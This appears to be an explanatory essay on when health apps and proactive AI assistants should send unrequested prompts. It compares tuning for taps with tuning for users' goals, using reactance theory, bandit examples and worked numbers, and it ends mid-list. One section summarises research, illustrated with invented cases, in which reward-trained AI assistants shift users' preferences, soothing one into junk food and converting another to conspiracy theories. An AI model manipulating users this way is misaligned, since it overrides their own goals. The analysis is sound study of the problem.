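# Timing AI messages for acceptance: fatigue, reactance and the user's own goals

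## Timing policies, receptivity and reactance

A timing policy is the rule software uses to decide, at any given moment, whether to send its user an unrequested message. Health apps use timing policies when they remind people to walk, breathe slowly or take a tablet, and proactive AI assistants use them when they offer help. Some policies are fixed, such as a reminder at six every evening. Others are learned, meaning the software tries different moments, records what the user does, and shifts its messages towards the moments that drew the response its designers chose to count. Often that response is a tap or a "yes", which is easy to record. It stands in for whether the message did the person any good, which is much harder to observe.

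Ruth, an invented user, has a desk job and high blood pressure. She installs a walking app and writes when she signs up that she wants to walk more. The next day the app sends her five prompts.

At 8:10 she is on a station platform. The app suggests getting off one stop early. She taps "OK" to clear the screen, boards, and gets off at her usual stop. The 11:00 prompt arrives during a meeting, while her phone is in her bag. At 13:05 she sees a banner on the lock screen, doesn't respond, and enjoys a twenty-minute walk round the park. At 16:30 she taps "yes" and walks for ten minutes, but loses her concentration on a report and has to finish it at home. At 20:15, in her first free half hour of the day, she taps "not now" with some irritation. An hour later she goes out anyway, and by bedtime she is glad she did.

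The good moments were 8:10 and 16:30 judging by taps, but 13:05 and perhaps 20:15 judging by Ruth's own view at bedtime. Real days are less tidy, and even in this example Ruth might have gone to the park without a prompt. Still, opening a message, acting on it and being glad of it are separate things. The app records automatically whether Ruth opened a message and can estimate from a step counter whether she acted on it, but somebody has to ask her whether she was glad of it.

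### The just-in-time adaptive intervention

Most research on the timing of health prompts takes its vocabulary from *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health* (Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2016). A JITAI is a health programme that uses data on a person's changing state to decide when and how to offer support. Nahum-Shani and colleagues wrote the paper because phones and sensors had advanced faster than the science, and developers had built many JITAIs with little evidence or theory behind them.

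*Personalized interventions for behaviour change* (Hsu, Whelan and colleagues, 2024), a review of 62 JITAIs, illustrates the framework's six parts with a physical activity app. The *distal outcome*, the programme's long-term goal, is a healthier heart. The *proximal outcome*, the short-term result each message should produce, is physical activity. The *decision points*, when the app chooses whether to send a message, occur throughout waking hours. The *tailoring variables*, the information used to make that choice, are how long the user has been sitting, the time of day, the location and the calendar. The *intervention options*, the messages the app can send, are activity prompts. The *decision rule* is to send a prompt if the user has sat for 50 minutes, is not in a moving vehicle and is not busy.

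A tap on a notification isn't one of those six parts by default, but a designer can use it as a tailoring variable (this user rarely answers before nine, so wait) or as a replacement for the proximal outcome. The second use causes trouble. The design already assumes that the proximal outcome leads to the distal one, in this case that more walking will mean a healthier heart. Measuring taps instead of walking adds the assumption that taps lead to walking.

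The framework also distinguishes three states a person can be in, which Dowling, Rodda and Merkouris (2023) define in *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions*. People are in a state of *vulnerability* when they are susceptible to a bad health outcome, such as when they have a strong craving to gamble. They are in a state of *opportunity* when they are susceptible to a change for the better, and in a state of *receptivity* when they are able and willing to receive the support and use it.

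People may not be receptive to support when they are vulnerable. In *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*, Elmer and colleagues (2025) prompted participants to seek support from people they knew, either after they reported distress or after they reported needing support. *Relational Ecological Momentary Assessment* (2026) reports that participants found the need-triggered prompts better timed and more helpful, but that only a minority of prompts led anyone to seek support, partly because participants thought nobody was available. Elmer and colleagues suspect that their question about need detected receptivity, or readiness to act on the suggestion, while the distress rule may have detected real distress that people did not see as a reason to turn to anyone. They leave open whether a decision rule should follow vulnerability or receptivity.

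High stress may increase users' need for support while making them less receptive to it. In *Insights on Designing the MINT (Micro-Interventions for Navigating Tension) Chatbot System*, Bolpagni, Piffer and colleagues (2026) spent four weeks using a chatbot that offered short stress exercises. They describe an inverted U in which the exercises did little for them when stress was too low, and they withdrew from the chatbot altogether when it was too high. This rests on the diaries and discussions of five colleagues, so it is a hypothesis rather than a measured curve. If it is right, a policy that sends more messages as stress rises will send the most when users are most likely to withdraw.

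Working systems often leave receptivity out. *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health* (2025), a review that found five distinct programmes, notes that designers did not always include it among the tailoring variables, and that they chose decision points for practical reasons, such as how many questionnaires a user would tolerate. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI). Hsu and colleagues found that some reserve the term for systems that sense a high-risk situation, while others apply it to any system in which an algorithm picks the time. Over half of the 62 programmes they examined tailored support using only users' self-reports. Such a programme has no current information about people who stop answering.

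### Receptivity and its stand-ins

Receptivity is a person's ability and willingness to receive, process and use a message at a given moment. Acceptance is the recorded response used as a proxy for receptivity. The two can differ, as when Ruth accepted on the platform although she wasn't receptive, and didn't accept at 13:05, when she was.

*Interruptibility* concerns how much a message disrupts what a person is doing. *Graphing the Everyday* (Jayasiriwardene, Mountford and colleagues, 2026) summarises Iqbal and Bailey's well-known finding that interruptions between tasks disrupt people much less than interruptions in the middle of one. But a policy that only looks for gaps between tasks can still choose a bad time. When Jayasiriwardene and colleagues had 16 people describe their day to a voice agent that looked for free time for a walk, some turned down slots that really were free. One cited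 energy levels. Others themselves distinguished being technically free from being ready to walk, and a calendar shows only whether someone is free.

*Engagement* covers a longer period, the use of a programme over days and weeks, and is also hard to interpret. For three weeks Bolpagni and colleagues mostly did as the chatbot prompted. Then they switched off every reminder overnight, and within two days four of the five had essentially abandoned it. They attributed their earlier diligence to curiosity and a sense of duty as researchers. The fifth kept using controlled breathing and deliberate walking when she felt tense, because the techniques had become her own. A programme that works may leave its user with little reason to open it, so falling engagement is consistent with success as well as failure.

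*A systematic review of just-in-time adaptive interventions (JITAIs) to promote physical activity* (Hardeman et al., 2019) recommends that future studies separately assess whether participants were receptive to messages, whether they intended to act, whether they followed the suggestions, and how their engagement changed over time. An open rate alone doesn't answer any of these questions. The review also recommends objective measures of activity that continue after the programme ends.

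### Why people stop answering

Response to prompts tends to fall, and researchers use several words for the fall that are worth keeping apart.

*Burden* is the time, attention and sometimes emotional effort that a prompt takes at the time. On weekdays the MINT chatbot sent questionnaires at 9:15 a.m. and 7:15 p.m., and an exercise at 6:15 p.m. If burden is the problem, the log should show people answering short requests and skipping long ones, then answering more again as soon as the requests get shorter or the day gets easier.

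*Intervention fatigue* is a decline in users' response to prompts, or their tolerance of them, caused by the number or burden of the prompts. Because it accumulates, a tired user should respond less with each additional week of prompting. The decline should affect all kinds of prompts and partly reverse after a pause.

*Habituation* can occur without annoyance. People respond less to a repeated stimulus because it is familiar, just as they stop noticing a ticking clock. In a log, this would look like slowly lengthening delays and fewer opens, with hardly anyone changing their settings. A new sound or wording should bring the response back for a time, but new wording doesn't help a user whose problem is the number of messages.

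*Reactance* is the motive to restore a freedom that feels threatened. It should appear more abruptly than fatigue, as an explicit refusal, a muted channel, a one-star review, or less walking after a prompt than in similar moments without one. A single badly worded message can cause it, whereas fatigue by definition takes more than one message.

These signatures are predictions from the definitions, and they depend on the user doing something visible. Most of the time, a user who does not want a message does nothing. Silence is consistent with all four accounts, and also with a phone left in a bag or a person who is already out walking. In the MINT diaries, silence also coincided with bad days. One participant missed every questionnaire on the day of a crisis at work, and another left three consecutive days blank and later remembered them as the worst of the month. Statisticians call such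 gaps *missing not at random*, because the chance that an answer is missing depends on what the answer would have been. Bolpagni and colleagues came to interpret their own silences as protective withdrawal, since answering had become one demand too many.

To tell these explanations apart, a designer has to either pause, reword or shorten the messages and see how the user responds, or ask the user directly. Asking gives the user one more message to answer.

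### Brehm's theory of reactance

Fatigue and habituation concern how often a message comes, while reactance concerns how the message affects a person's sense of being in charge. Reactance has the most developed theory of the three, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) reviews the six decades of work since.

Reactance theory has four steps. First, people have a freedom, meaning something they know they can do and feel capable of doing. Second, something threatens that freedom by limiting it, or eliminates it. An attempt at persuasion counts as a threat, and a favour can too, if the recipient feels pressed to return it. Third, the threat arouses reactance, a motive to get the freedom back. Fourth, the person acts on that motive. They may do what the threat was meant to prevent, which researchers call a boomerang effect.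 In one study, underage college students drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. People may also restore the freedom indirectly, by watching or encouraging others who still exercise it, or they may turn against the source of the threat. Meanwhile, the blocked option often becomes more attractive.

Brehm expected reactance to be stronger when the threat is severe, when the intent to persuade is obvious, and when the freedom serves a need that nothing else can serve. Timing affects the last condition. Half an hour on the sofa is a small freedom, but at 20:15 it is the only one of its kind Ruth has left that day, so the same words should meet more resistance then than at lunchtime. Rosenberg and colleagues find good experimental support for the effect of severity, but very little work on whether irreplaceable freedoms provoke more reactance than others.

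Ruth could still feel that the prompts threaten her freedom even though she asked for them. The theory concerns what a person believes they are free to do at the moment of the threat, and consent given on Sunday does not settle how a message feels on Thursday. In the MINT study, one participant had just turned on a games console to relax when a reminder came, and he said the bot was "stealing the only space of peace" he had managed to carve out. He was the bot's lead developer, so it is hard to think of a user who had consented more fully. Nobody measured his reactance, however, and irritation alone does not establish it.

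Persistence makes matters worse, by people's accounts. One participant in a study by Jayasiriwardene and colleagues reported telling the voice agent many times that no help was needed, while it kept insisting on a time for the walk. The general effect of repetition on reactance is less clear, and theorists have proposed mechanisms with opposite effects. Siegel and Rosenberg suggest a *reactive spiral*, in which a first threat leaves people angry and alert, so that a second one soon afterwards provokes more reactance than it would have alone. Schumpe and colleagues describe a *decoy* effect, in which people vent their resistance on the first message and have less left for the next. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that when attempts to restore a freedom keep failing, people may give up and feel helpless. *Reactance as a result of repeated threats and an intervening restoration* (1976), a doctoral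 dissertation, found more reactance when successive threats came from different sources, and suggested that people experience repeated threats from one source as a single long one. If so, an app's tenth prompt of the week continues an earlier threat, because the app is one source. For a timing policy, the spiral is the main concern, because it makes the gap between messages matter as well as the moment of each. Helplessness is also a concern, because in a usage log a user who had given up would look the same as a calm one.

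### Measuring reactance

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly, and for decades researchers inferred it from its consequences, such as a boomerang effect. That changed in 2005, when Dillard and Shen tested four models of what reactance consists of. The data favoured an "intertwined" model, in which reactance consists of both anger and negative thoughts, occurring together. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* (Sittenthaler et al., 2015) reports that a later meta-analysis of 20 studies supported the same model.

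Researchers usually measure reactance with a short questionnaire. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a web-based trial with 4,013 participants, uses a typical one. Participants report whether the message made them feel irritated, annoyed, aggravated or angry (four items) and whether their thoughts while watching were mostly unfavourable, negative or bad (three items). The reactance score is the average of these seven items. Four separate items measure the felt threat to freedom, for example whether the message "tried to make a decision for me".

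The separate threat items matter because a dull or inaccurate message can also annoy people and make them think badly of it, which would not be reactance in Brehm's sense. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore recommend modelling a sequence in which perceived threat comes first and predicts the anger and negative thoughts. They also record a continuing dispute over whether coders should judge people's written thoughts or people should rate their own, and a worry that researchers developed the scale mostly on students reading persuasive messages. *Don't touch that dial* has since applied the same measures to smart thermostats that change their own settings. But every version of the scale needs a person to answer questions. Counts of dismissed notifications don't measure anger, so a claim based only on logs that an app's users are "showing reactance" is an inference about motive.

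### Stated goals and reflective preferences

If taps are a poor standard for a timing policy, the obvious replacement is what the user wants, which could mean at least two things. A *stated goal* is what users said they wanted from the system when they set it up or were asked to reflect. A *reflective preference* is what they endorse after consideration, which may differ from both their stated goal and what they choose in the moment.

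Gambling Habit Hacker, one of two apps that Dowling and colleagues describe, is for people who want to keep to their own spending limits. It prompts them three times a day to report how they are doing. If their intention to keep to the limit has weakened, the app classes the moment as one of "goal vulnerability" and encourages them to plan how they will cope. This rule clearly gives the user's stated goal priority over their later wavering. That seems right for gambling, and it is what these users signed up for.

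It is less obviously right for Ruth. Suppose her intention to walk weakens in the third week. She may be tired and need encouragement, her knee may hurt, or she may have taken up swimming. All three cases produce the same low score on a questionnaire about strength of intention. People revise their goals, often for good reasons, and a system that treats every revision as a lapse will put the most pressure on someone who has sensibly changed her mind. It will also threaten her freedom to change her mind, which she surely believes she has.

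The original goal may also have been the mistaken one. People fill in sign-up forms before they have tried the programme, and they choose from the options offered. Ruth typed "walk more" into a walking app because she wanted to lower her blood pressure. The MINT chatbot asked users at the start how they preferred to learn and tailored its exercises to their answers, but the exercises often felt slower and more effortful than what people already did, such as running or singing in the car. Bolpagni and colleagues concluded that a system should begin by finding out what already works for someone.

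Reflective preference seems a better authority than the tap because it allows for second thoughts, but the answer depends on when and how someone asks. Ruth will give one answer at bedtime after a pleasant walk and another at 16:40 with an unfinished report. Calling the bedtime answer the considered one is already a judgement, and a designer who decides which of a user's moods count as reflection has a good deal of power over her. These problems do not justify relying on the tap instead, but they suggest treating a stated goal as provisional, asking about it again after people have used the programme for a while, and taking a conflict between the goal and later judgements as possible evidence against the goal.

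### How a system learns when to send

The simplest timing policy needs no learning. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* (2025), a methods review, describes it as sending messages at a reasonable fixed time or at one chosen at random from several. The review recommends this policy particularly for new users, about whom the system has no information yet. Learning starts when the results of earlier choices influence later ones.

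At each decision point the system notes the context, say the hour and whether the user is at home. It either sends a message or stays silent. A little later it receives a number, the *reward*, which the designers have defined in advance. For each kind of moment it keeps an estimate of the reward that sending brings, and it corrects the estimate after every attempt:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward − old estimate)

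In this example, the reward is 1 for an accepting tap and 0 for anything else, every estimate starts at 0.5, and the step size is 0.1. When Ruth taps "OK" by reflex on the platform, the estimate for that moment rises to 0.55, and when she taps "not now" on the sofa, the estimate for the evening falls to 0.45. After twenty days of the same behaviour, the estimates are about 0.94 for the platform and 0.06 for the sofa. The system now prompts her mainly on the platform, although prompts there have never led her to walk further.

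A system that always chose the moment with the highest estimate could settle too early on a mediocre one, so it also has to explore, trying moments that currently look worse in case the estimate is wrong. Computer scientists call these methods *multi-armed bandits*, after a gambler who must find out which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. A *contextual* bandit also takes account of circumstances such as the weather, so what it learns on one rainy day can inform its choice on another.

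The same procedure works whatever the reward measures. If the designers replace taps with steps in the following half hour, it favours 13:05 and 16:30 and stops sending messages on the platform. Because people also walk when no message comes, the system can estimate how much more Ruth walks after a prompt than after silence, and a trip to the park that she would have made anyway does not count as an effect of the prompt. With taps alone as the reward, silence always scores zero and a message always has some chance of scoring one, so the system never gains by staying silent unless its designers subtract a penalty for each message or cap the number.

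An ordinary bandit also judges each decision only by its immediate reward. If the third prompt of the day makes Ruth more likely to ignore all of tomorrow's prompts, the bandit doesn't count that effect when it scores the third prompt. Fatigue and reactance both have delayed effects like this. Full *reinforcement learning* methods also count later rewards, so they can in principle learn when not to send a prompt, but they need far more data, and a single user generates only a few decisions a day.

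Taps are appealing in large part because of that scarcity. A tap arrives in seconds and a step count within half an hour. Ruth's blood pressure may take three months to change. By then the app will have sent her about 450 prompts, and there will be little chance of telling which of them helped.

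## When maximising acceptance departs from the user's goal

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set out a rule for when software should interrupt people: it should act unasked only when acting has a higher expected value for the user than doing nothing. A policy that maximises acceptance follows a different rule, and how much this harms the user depends largely on things that a log of taps doesn't record.

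### Expected benefit against expected cost

The test case was LookOut, a program that read each email as its user opened it, estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something, and could then offer to open the calendar. Let b be what users gain when the program helps with something they want, compared with its staying silent, and c what they lose when it offers help they don't want. If p is the probability that they want help, acting is better than silence when

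p × b > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (b + c)

Suppose wanted help benefits the user three times as much as an unwanted offer harms them. The program should then act whenever p, the probability that the user wants help, is above 25%. If an unwanted offer does three times as much harm because the user is concentrating on something else, the threshold rises to 50%. LookOut could also ask before acting. A question usually annoys people less than a wrong action but helps them less than a right one, so Horvitz derives two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

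*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, written in 1999 and posted online in 2013) applies the same reasoning to email alerts. An alert's value is how much the user gains from seeing the message sooner than they otherwise would, minus the harm of the interruption. If a message loses one unit of value a minute and an interruption does 20 units of harm, the system should alert someone who would next check their email in 45 minutes, but not someone who would check in ten. Several messages can share one interruption, so a bundle may justify an alert when no single message does.

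Current systems use much the same objective. *PASK* (2026) describes an AI agent that follows a stream of text and decides at each step whether to stay silent. The agent aims to maximise the value of its help minus a weighted penalty for interrupting, summed over time, with later steps counting for less.

Acceptance doesn't appear in any of these formulas. LookOut learned its timing from behaviour, mainly by recording how long people spent on an email before they opened the calendar themselves. People spent longer on longer messages, up to a limit, and LookOut could delay its offers to match. Opening a calendar unprompted is good evidence of wanting it at that moment, and stronger evidence than tapping "yes" to an offer, because the offer helped to produce the tap.

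Buschek (2020), in *Timing AI in HCI*, separates two things a system might learn from such data: how to interrupt as little as possible, and how to be as useful as possible. A system that learned only to minimise interruption would look for moments when the user has nothing else to do, whether or not a prompt helps then, and a system tuned for acceptance can end up doing the same.

### Drift

Drift is the loss, measured in the user's stated goal, from tuning timing to acceptance instead of to that goal. Write G for the goal value that a user can expect from a policy. Then

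drift = G(best goal-tuned policy) − G(acceptance-tuned policy)

where both policies choose from the same options with the same information. Drift can't be negative, because nothing in the set beats the best goal-tuned policy. It is a comparison with the best available policy and not with silence, so a policy with a large drift may still do its user some good.

Omar, an invented user, wants to walk more. His walking app may send him one prompt a day, at one of three times.

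| Time | Chance he accepts | Share of acceptances that cause an extra walk | Extra walks per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| 18:00 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| 21:00 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |

At 12:30 the user is often too busy to accept a prompt to walk, but half the time that he does accept, he takes a walk he would not otherwise have taken. At 18:00 he usually walks without a prompt. At 21:00 he is on the sofa and readily taps "yes", but he is unlikely to get up. Tuning for acceptance therefore selects 21:00, while tuning for his goal selects 12:30. Over 30 days, prompting at 21:00 adds 0.9 walks, whereas prompting at 12:30 would add 4.5. The difference is 3.6 walks, or 0.12 a day.

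Choosing among the three times at random, with no learning at all, would give him 0.075 extra walks a day, two and a half times as many as the policy tuned for acceptance.

Acceptance tuning does have the advantage of speed. An experimenter needs about 40 prompts at each time of day to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between acceptance rates of 0.60 and 0.30 at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose Omar walks without a prompt on four days in ten at both 12:30 and 21:00. Detecting that a prompt adds 0.15 walks at one time and 0.03 at the other takes roughly 500 prompts and 500 occasions without one at each time, which would take Omar more than five years. No app can learn this from one person, so a goal-tuned system has to pool data from many users, and the pooled answer may be wrong for Omar. Drift, as defined here, is a comparison of finished policies and excludes the errors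 each makes while learning.

### Counting acceptances and measuring their rate

"Maximise acceptance" can mean maximising the number of prompts that people accept or the proportion. When people tire of prompts, these two goals lead to different schedules.

Suppose Omar has a 0.60 chance of accepting the first prompt, and each prompt he receives multiplies that chance by 0.97. Over 30 days, one prompt a day yields about 12 acceptances and three a day yields about 19, so a system rewarded for each acceptance would send three. But by the end of the month, the chance that Omar accepts the next prompt would be about 0.04, compared with 0.24 at one a day. A system rewarded for the acceptance rate would send one a day instead, because the rate is 40% at one a day and 21% at three. It would get an even higher rate, 60%, by sending a single prompt and then stopping.

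The advantage of three prompts a day depends on how long acceptances are counted. With these numbers, the total can never exceed 20, however many prompts the app sends. One prompt a day would also reach 19 acceptances, by day 90. The extra prompts mostly brought forward acceptances that would have come later, but a 30-day trial would show a gain of more than 50%.

A constant decay is too pessimistic in one respect, because people recover. *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2017) introduced a learning method for actions that lose their effect with repetition and can regain it later. Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025), in *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, developed the idea for health prompts and tested it on data from two trials, one on physical activity and one on bipolar disorder. Their method lost less reward than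 the existing methods they compared it with.

The count reward looks worse if Omar's willingness to accept prompts can recover. Suppose that each night he regains a tenth of the willingness he has lost. His chance of accepting the day's first prompt then settles at about 0.47 with one prompt a day and 0.34 with three. Three prompts a day yield about one acceptance daily, and one prompt a day yields about half that. The count reward therefore favours more messages for as long as the app runs, and no longer only in a short trial.

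Now apply the same fatigue, without recovery, to Omar's three times of day, and let the app send at any combination of them. Each prompt lowers acceptance at all three times, and the share of acceptances that cause a walk stays the same. These are four of the seven possible schedules, over 30 days:

| Schedule | Acceptances | Acceptance rate | Extra walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:30 only | 6.0 | 20% | 3.0 |
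| 21:00 only | 12.0 | 40% | 0.6 |
| 18:00 and 21:00 | 14.7 | 24% | 1.1 |
| All three times | 13.9 | 15% | 2.4 |

Of the seven schedules, sending only at 21:00 gives the highest acceptance rate, and sending at both 18:00 and 21:00 gives the most acceptances. Sending only at 12:30 gives the fewest acceptances but helps Omar most, because it produces the most walks.

Some health apps subtract a burden term from the reward, and a formula for the time saved by code suggestions subtracts the time spent reading them. But a fixed penalty per message only affects how many messages the system sends. Among schedules of one prompt a day, the penalty lowers every score equally, so 21:00 still ranks above 12:30.

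### Acceptance that the prompt did not cause

At 18:00 Omar often accepts because he was going out anyway. Marketers face the same problem when deciding whom to send an offer. They address it with *uplift modelling*, which sorts people by what they would do with and without the message. *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) gives the standard four groups. "Sure things" buy either way, "lost causes" buy neither way, "persuadables" buy only if contacted, and "do-not-disturbs" buy only if left alone. A message increases sales only among persuadables. A model that predicts who will buy after receiving an offer can't tell them from sure things, because both groups buy. *Iterative Causal Segmentation* (2024) therefore rejects such predictions as a substitute for estimating the offer's effect.

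For a timing policy, moments can be sorted in the same way. The quantity of interest is

uplift = chance of a walk with a prompt − chance of a walk with silence

If Omar walks on 60% of evenings without an 18:00 prompt, he walks on 64.5% with one. The app records him accepting 45% of the prompts, but on most of those evenings he would have walked anyway.

Do-not-disturb moments are harder to spot because the harm comes from prompts he refuses. At 21:00 he refuses 40% of prompts. If one refusal in ten irritates him enough to skip a walk he would have taken, the 21:00 prompts prevent 0.04 walks a day and cause 0.03. Prompting at 21:00, when acceptance is highest, is then slightly worse than not prompting. Reactance theory gives a reason to expect such moments, but a system that learns from acceptance gives every refusal a score of zero, when some should be negative.

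To estimate uplift, a system has to stay silent at random some of the time and record what happens. Li and colleagues build this in by setting a minimum and maximum probability for each option, so that the system keeps testing the alternative even when one option looks better. Their simulations suggest that this reduces reward only modestly. A step counter records how much someone walks even when the system stays silent, but an AI assistant that offers to rewrite a paragraph may have no way to find out, after staying silent, whether the writer would have welcomed the help.

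### Delayed costs and the value of waiting

Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, simulated an assistant that, unlike an ordinary bandit, accounts for how each message affects later ones. It advises a person on a series of decisions, some familiar and some not. The advice is always right, and the person follows it with a probability that represents their engagement. Each piece of unneeded advice cuts engagement by 30%, so five in a row take it from 100% to about 17%. Engagement recovers when advice prevents a mistake or when the person makes one.

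In an illustrative run of 100 decisions simulated by Steyvers and Mayer, constant advice led to 85% correct decisions and no advice to 77%. An assistant that planned ahead reached 91% by keeping quiet about familiar decisions, so that the person still listened when unfamiliar ones came. In a wider set of simulations with the same settings, constant advice led to 83.6% correct decisions, no advice to 65.1% and planned advice to 86.6%, a gain of about three points over constant advice. When the simulated person got even familiar decisions wrong a fifth of the time, constant advice was the best policy. Steyvers and Mayer put no explicit penalty on interrupting, but it can still reduce the assistant's reward, which is based on correct decisions, because a person who has stopped listening makes fewer of them. The simulations included no real users, and the speed at which engagement falls is an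 assumption.

A study of text autocomplete gives reason to doubt that the delayed harms of interrupting are always large. *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024) examines when a far-sighted system would wait and a short-sighted one would interrupt. Suppose someone has typed "th" and is equally likely to want "this" or "they". The short-sighted system may suggest a word at once, while the far-sighted one waits for the next letter, which shows which word is wanted. They differ only if reading a suggestion takes long enough for a wrong guess to do harm, but not so long that the short-sighted system waits too. In this example, with the study's default value for eye movement, reading a letter would have to take between about 0.29 and 0.44 times as long as typing one. The study's default estimate is about 0.08.

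When Chitnis and colleagues compared the two policies on 500 common words, the policies disagreed in at most about 2% of situations. In a typing test with nine people, looking at a suggestion delayed typing by about 10 milliseconds if the suggestion was right and 50 if it was wrong. The researchers found no evidence that earlier suggestions made people less likely to accept later ones. The sample was very small, and a grey word on a screen interrupts people much less than a phone buzzing at dinner. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that fatigue works the same way everywhere.

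Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of AI assistants that act unasked, put waiting at the centre of their decision model. At each moment the assistant may stay silent, ask a question, offer help that the user can reject, or act. Each step earns a score: the immediate benefit to the task, plus long-term benefit that the user endorses, minus the costs of interruptions, questions, mistakes and lost privacy. The assistant then compares

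advantage = value of the best permitted intervention − value of silence

and intervenes only if the advantage is positive. The value of silence includes the chance to intervene later with better information.

Suppose that at 12:20 the app can't detect whether Omar's meeting has finished, but will be able to in ten minutes. A prompt now would cause 0.08 extra walks on average. At 12:30 there is a 50% chance that he will be free, in which case a prompt would cause 0.20 extra walks on average. If he is still busy, the app will send nothing. Waiting therefore yields an average of 0.10 extra walks, so the app should wait even though a prompt at 12:20 would do some good. A system that compared sending now only with never sending would wrongly send the prompt at 12:20.

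In the model, Omar's responses change the assistant's estimate of his state, meaning his needs, his goals and how interruptible he is. The assistant's interventions also change that state. A prompt that irritates him today lowers the value of tomorrow's, and the model counts that loss when valuing today's prompt. Even if Omar accepts many suggestions, he hasn't authorised the assistant to start acting without asking.

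Better planning doesn't fix a poorly chosen reward. If the same far-sighted method were rewarded for taps, it would learn to space out its prompts so that Omar kept tapping, and it would still send them at 21:00. Tang and colleagues therefore treat acceptance as evidence to interpret. They argue that acceptance as a reward "favors moments that are easy to accept", and that a high acceptance rate may come from choosing users who readily accept prompts or from persuasive default settings.

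### Impulsive and reflective choices

So far, a tap has been a poor guide to what Omar does afterwards, and it can also be a poor guide to what he wants. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare online platforms to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

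Their model divides the user of a content feed in two. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. Each item gives system 2 an average value of v while it remains interested, and the time would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, system 2 is still interested with probability q. System 1 wants another item with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call *moreishness*, and whenever it does, the user carries on regardless of system 2. For a user who visits at all, the averages work out as

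items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness increases how much the user views but reduces what they gain from it. Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5. With no moreishness (p = 0), the user views two items and gains 4. At p = 0.5 they view three and gain 3, and at p = 0.8 they view six and gain nothing. If p rises further, system 2 foresees a loss and the user stops visiting. A platform that tracked only viewing would see it triple and then drop to zero. The platform in the model cares only about its users' welfare, so the problem comes from how it interprets their behaviour rather than from a conflict over profit.

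Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial in only two ways. Either it tempts people more strongly to keep consuming, or it holds their interest for longer while giving them less benefit per item, as when a series of long instructional videos replaces one short one.

The model describes feeds, so applying it to prompts is an inference. In a walking app, the closest equivalent to moreishness would be anything that makes "yes" easy to tap without thinking, such as a large green button or a streak that the user doesn't want to break. An assistant judged by how many replies it gets could reproduce the other problem by asking four questions where one would do. The model also assumes that system 2 is a better guide than impulse, which is wrong for someone who agrees to a walk on impulse and enjoys it.

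### Policies that change what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption that the user's preferences are fixed. In one of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well, so the assistant soothes her. Alice ends up eating fast food, content with it and approving of the assistant, which would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

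Carroll and colleagues model a person as having several possible states of mind, each with its own way of scoring what the AI does. The AI's actions can move the person from one state to another. Training on clicks or taps scores each action according to the person's state of mind at the time. In a second example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes them. The first one scores −100 and changes his mind, and each later one scores +100. The total is positive from the third onwards, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead converts him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases. If the changed person would give higher scores on average, a system that plans far enough ahead will get a higher total score by changing them.

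A longer planning horizon, the remedy for fatigue, lets a system account for delayed harm, such as the trust lost when clickbait wins a click. But it also gives the system time to gain acceptance by changing the user, so no choice of horizon removes both problems.

Scoring everything by the person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either allows influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious objective accepts only policies that every version of the person would prefer to having no system, and in several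 examples the only such policy is to do nothing.

Measuring drift against a stated goal has the same difficulty. Suppose Omar signs up to walk 30 minutes a day, and after three months says that ten is plenty. A policy that now prompts him for ten-minute walks has drifted from his first goal but not from his current one. He may have learned what suits him, or the prompts may have led him to settle for whatever he was likely to accept. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with how the person would have changed without the system, which suggests asking similar users who received no prompts how much they now want to walk. If their goals shrank just as much, the prompts probably weren't the cause.

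These examples are invented. They illustrate what a reward encourages, but they are not evidence that any deployed system has behaved this way. An app that controls only when a message is sent has little room to change anyone's goals. The risk seems greater when the app also writes the message and sets the target.

### When acceptance is a sound proxy

If an app sends one prompt a day and each acceptance causes between m and M extra walks, whatever the hour, then acceptance tuning delivers at least m/M of the best possible result. This is because it chooses the hour with the most acceptances, each of which causes at least m extra walks, and no other hour can do better than that same number of acceptances causing M walks each. If an acceptance always causes between 0.4 and 0.5 walks, the user loses at most a fifth of the achievable benefit. For Omar the range is 0.05 to 0.5, so he is guaranteed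 only a tenth of the best possible result, and he actually gets a fifth.

The guarantee, and acceptance tuning more generally, relies on several conditions:

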